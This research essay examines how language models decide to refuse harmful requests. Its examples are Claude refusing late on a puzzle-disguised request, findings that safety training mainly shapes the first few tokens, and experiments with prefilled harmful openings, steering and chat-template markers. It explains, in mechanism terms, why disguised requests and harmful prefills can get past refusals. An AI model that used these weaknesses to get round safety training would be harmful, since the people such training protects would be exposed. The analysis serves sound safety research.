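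The model is more likely to refuse at the start of a new sentence. In the graph for the word "However", which begins the refusal, harmful-request features combine with features that mark a new sentence. Another group of refusal features makes "However" less likely and promotes "I", the usual start of a direct refusal. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, it continued to answer. The new-sentence features therefore seem to allow the refusal by changing where the model attends. Attribution graphs do not explain where the model attends, so this graph accounts for the wording of the refusal better than for its timing.

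Open models also seem to recognise harm late. *HARC* measured signals for harm and refusal while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were writing harmful answers. For some disguised requests, the harm signal was low when the model read the request but high while it wrote the answer. The refusal signal often rose too, but the researchers infer that it came too late to change the reply. They then trained both models to activate the two signals together on harmful requests, while reading the request and while writing the reply. After this training, harmfulness scores for replies to disguised requests fell by more than three quarters on average. Because the training changed both stages, this reduction does not show how much a stronger signal during the reply contributed.

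### Could the puzzle have suppressed a default?

The toy formula can describe this competition if we add a pull to continue, which is zero at the start of a reply, high in the middle of a sentence and low at the start of a new one. The model refuses when its refusal score is greater than this pull. Both accounts can then produce the same sequence of events.

| Moment | Pull to continue | Added-response account | Default account | Result |
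|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 0 | −3, no harm recognised | 2 − 5 = −3, puzzle suppresses refusal | Answers |
| Request restated | 4 | −3 + 5 = +2, harm recognised | +2, suppression has ended | Continues |
| Next sentence | 1 | +2 | +2 | Refuses |

The delay therefore favours neither account. On the added-response account, the score rises in the second row because harm features become active, while on the default account it rises because the benign features of the puzzle become inactive.

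Lindsey and colleagues observed the harm features becoming active but do not report whether any features of the puzzle stopped suppressing refusal. Their graphs show only active features, so they could easily miss such suppression.

The early intervention is better evidence because it added a harm feature while the puzzle was still in place. If the puzzle was suppressing a default refusal, and harm features contribute nothing to the score, the model should have kept answering. To explain the result, a defender of the default account would have to claim that the harm feature switches off the puzzle's benign features. That is possible, but no measurement supports it, and it would make recognised harm part of the explanation again.

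The researchers also measured features just before the model began its reply. The chat format was fully present by then, but two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals were only about 2 percent as active as they were on the plain question. The added-response account predicts this if the network has recognised no harm. The default account can explain it only if the puzzle had already suppressed refusal by then.

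A third feature, often related to refusal but less specific, was at 30 percent. This could be a weak push towards refusal from the chat format or a response to something suspicious in the wording. Measuring the same feature on a request for a soup recipe would only partly distinguish these explanations.

Removing the puzzle's features at the start of the turn would be a more direct test. If the model then refused before any harm features became active, the puzzle must have been suppressing a default. The researchers would need to make sure the model had not deciphered the hidden word, or it could be refusing because it recognised the request.

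### Why refusals concentrate in the first words

Claude's late refusal is unusual compared with earlier findings on open models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

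The researchers then compared each chat model with its base model at successive positions in harmful answers. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions for the next token by

difference = sum over all tokens w of p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to token w, and q(w) is the probability that the base model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training seemed to have mainly changed how the models begin a reply.

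Base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with one of five refusal openings, the figure fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. Safety training can therefore produce refusals mostly by making such openings more likely.

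When the chat models had to continue from the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over half as the opening grew longer. Claude also tends to continue such answers, but it can refuse when it starts a new sentence.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write example replies for models rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so training can rarely correct what would follow one.

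Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation. If a model already gives the correct next token a probability of p, the usual training loss pushes up the score of that token in proportion to

1 − p

Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05. The push on that word is then 0.95. If the model gives a later word a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is well under way, the push on that word is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common training methods, assuming that the base model becomes nearly certain of each later word.

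Real models are less certain of the next word than this example assumes. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions, but the researchers treat values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At that probability, the push is still 0.5, about half as strong as on the first word in this example. The argument therefore explains why training favours the opening words, but not why training's effect should nearly disappear after them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests an additional cause. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them also receive training signals from later parts of the reply.

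Different training can extend the effect further into the reply. Qi and colleagues changed the model's later predictions by training it on examples that begin with harmful text and return to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppresses unsafe words throughout the reply. On the paper's measure, suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its own method trains the model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers, which makes the effect of training largest around the decision rather than in the first few words.

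How early a model refuses depends partly on its training, and is weak evidence of whether refusal is its default. Qi and colleagues compared chat and base models on harmful requests, where both accounts predict that the chat model will be more likely to open with a refusal. To distinguish the accounts, we need to know what causes the chat model to open with a refusal.

### What the opening words decide

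Steering can cause a refusal just by changing the first word of the reply. Kazei tested this on 30 questions about recent events that Qwen3-1.7B normally answers wrongly. The test compared steering with a method that forces the first word without editing the activations.

| Intervention | Replies judged to be refusals |
|---|---|
| Steering towards refusal | 30% |
| Forcing the first word "As" | 37% |
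| Forcing the first word "No" | 27% |

With steering, 97 percent of the replies opened with a word typical of the model's refusals, but most then answered the question. Forcing replies to open with that word had about the same effect, which suggests that steering works by selecting the opening and that ordinary text prediction produces the rest. With only 30 questions, each percentage could be off by about 15 points either way, so the two methods could differ somewhat.

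A reply that opens with a refusal word doesn't always end in a refusal. On questions that Qwen normally answers correctly, the strongest steering made every reply open with a refusal word, but 53 percent still gave the right answer. Even without steering, all 12 of Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers to questions about recent events opened with refusal words. The Claude case is the reverse, because the model starts to answer and then refuses.

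This slightly strengthens the case that Llama declines by default when it lacks knowledge. It refused the other 475 questions about recent events that it failed, so nearly all its failures on that set seem to begin like refusals. As before, the dates in the questions may be the trigger.

Refusal openings had a larger effect in the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, probably because those openings were more explicit. "As" can begin a knowledge refusal or an ordinary answer ("As of 2024, the director was"), whereas "I cannot" leaves few ways to continue except by refusing. The most explicit of Qi and colleagues' five openings, "I apologize, but I cannot", led to the fewest harmful replies in both base models. The two studies also concern different kinds of refusal, so Kazei's result may not apply to steering for safety refusals.

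Even so, it shows how adding a refusal direction just before the reply can bypass whatever normally determines the first word, whether that is the chat format or harm features.

### A default or a checkpoint?

If the first words matter so much, the markers that begin the assistant's turn are a natural place to look for the source of refusal. These markers could push the model towards refusal by themselves, as the default account requires. The model could also use them to collect information from the preceding text, and refuse only if it has found harm there.

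Several findings are consistent with a checkpoint. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that safety decisions in various chat models depend heavily on information gathered at the template tokens, which sit between the user's request and the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at the end of the instruction and the refusal signal after the template, an order that also fits a checkpoint.

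A checkpoint should have little effect after harmless text. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that inactive refusal features in Gemma 2 became active at a new turn, but this was on a single prompt with harmful text, so it can't test that prediction. The researchers also used transcoders trained on the base model, so the features may not match the chat model's exactly. A larger set of experiments on Gemma 2 9B recorded the model's replies, rather than its features, after both harmful and harmless text.

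| Text before the new turn | Replies that refused after the markers |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens of a harmful answer, four datasets | 79.2–93.6% |
| Ordinary answers, seven benchmarks | 0–0.6% |
| Answers to harmless but alarming questions, XSTest | 6.2% |

Without the new markers, the model refused at most 1.3 percent of the time after the same 500 tokens of harmful text. Starting a new turn therefore had a large effect after harmful text and almost none after ordinary answers. This rules out the simplest version of the default account, in which starting a turn causes a refusal whatever comes before it. The higher rate on XSTest suggests that the model responds to signs of harm in the text, even when they are misleading.

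The default account can still explain these results if benign features suppress refusal at every new turn. The seven benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which are easy to recognise as harmless.

The harmful cases are also ambiguous because the user's original request is still in the conversation. A new turn may just give the model another chance to refuse that request, whatever the partial answer contains. Some evidence suggests that the answer matters too. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations on the markers hardly distinguished harmful from harmless conversations at the start of the reply, but they distinguished them increasingly well as the answer continued.

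The markers may partly have reflected differences in style, because one specially trained GPT model wrote all the harmful answers while the harmless examples came from elsewhere. Style is less likely to explain the refusals, since Gemma was not trained to tell these two collections of text apart.

Researchers could use Claude's puzzle to help separate the effects of the request and the answer. They could begin a new assistant turn just after the model has restated the request, leaving the puzzle in the conversation. The chat format and the puzzle would be the same as at the start of the first turn, but the network would now represent the harm clearly. An immediate refusal would suggest that the model checks for harm at the turn markers. If the model went on answering, something in the puzzle or in the answer it had begun might still be suppressing refusal.

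Testing whether refusal is a default requires starting a new turn after text that is neither harmful nor recognisably benign, such as a passage of invented words. Gemma 2 suits this test because its weights are open and researchers have already identified features linked to refusal in it. If those features became strongly active on the turn markers after such text, and the model refused on safety grounds, the start of a turn would be pushing the model towards refusal even without harmful text. If the features stayed as weak as they are during a harmful continuation, the markers would instead be a point where the model checks for harm.
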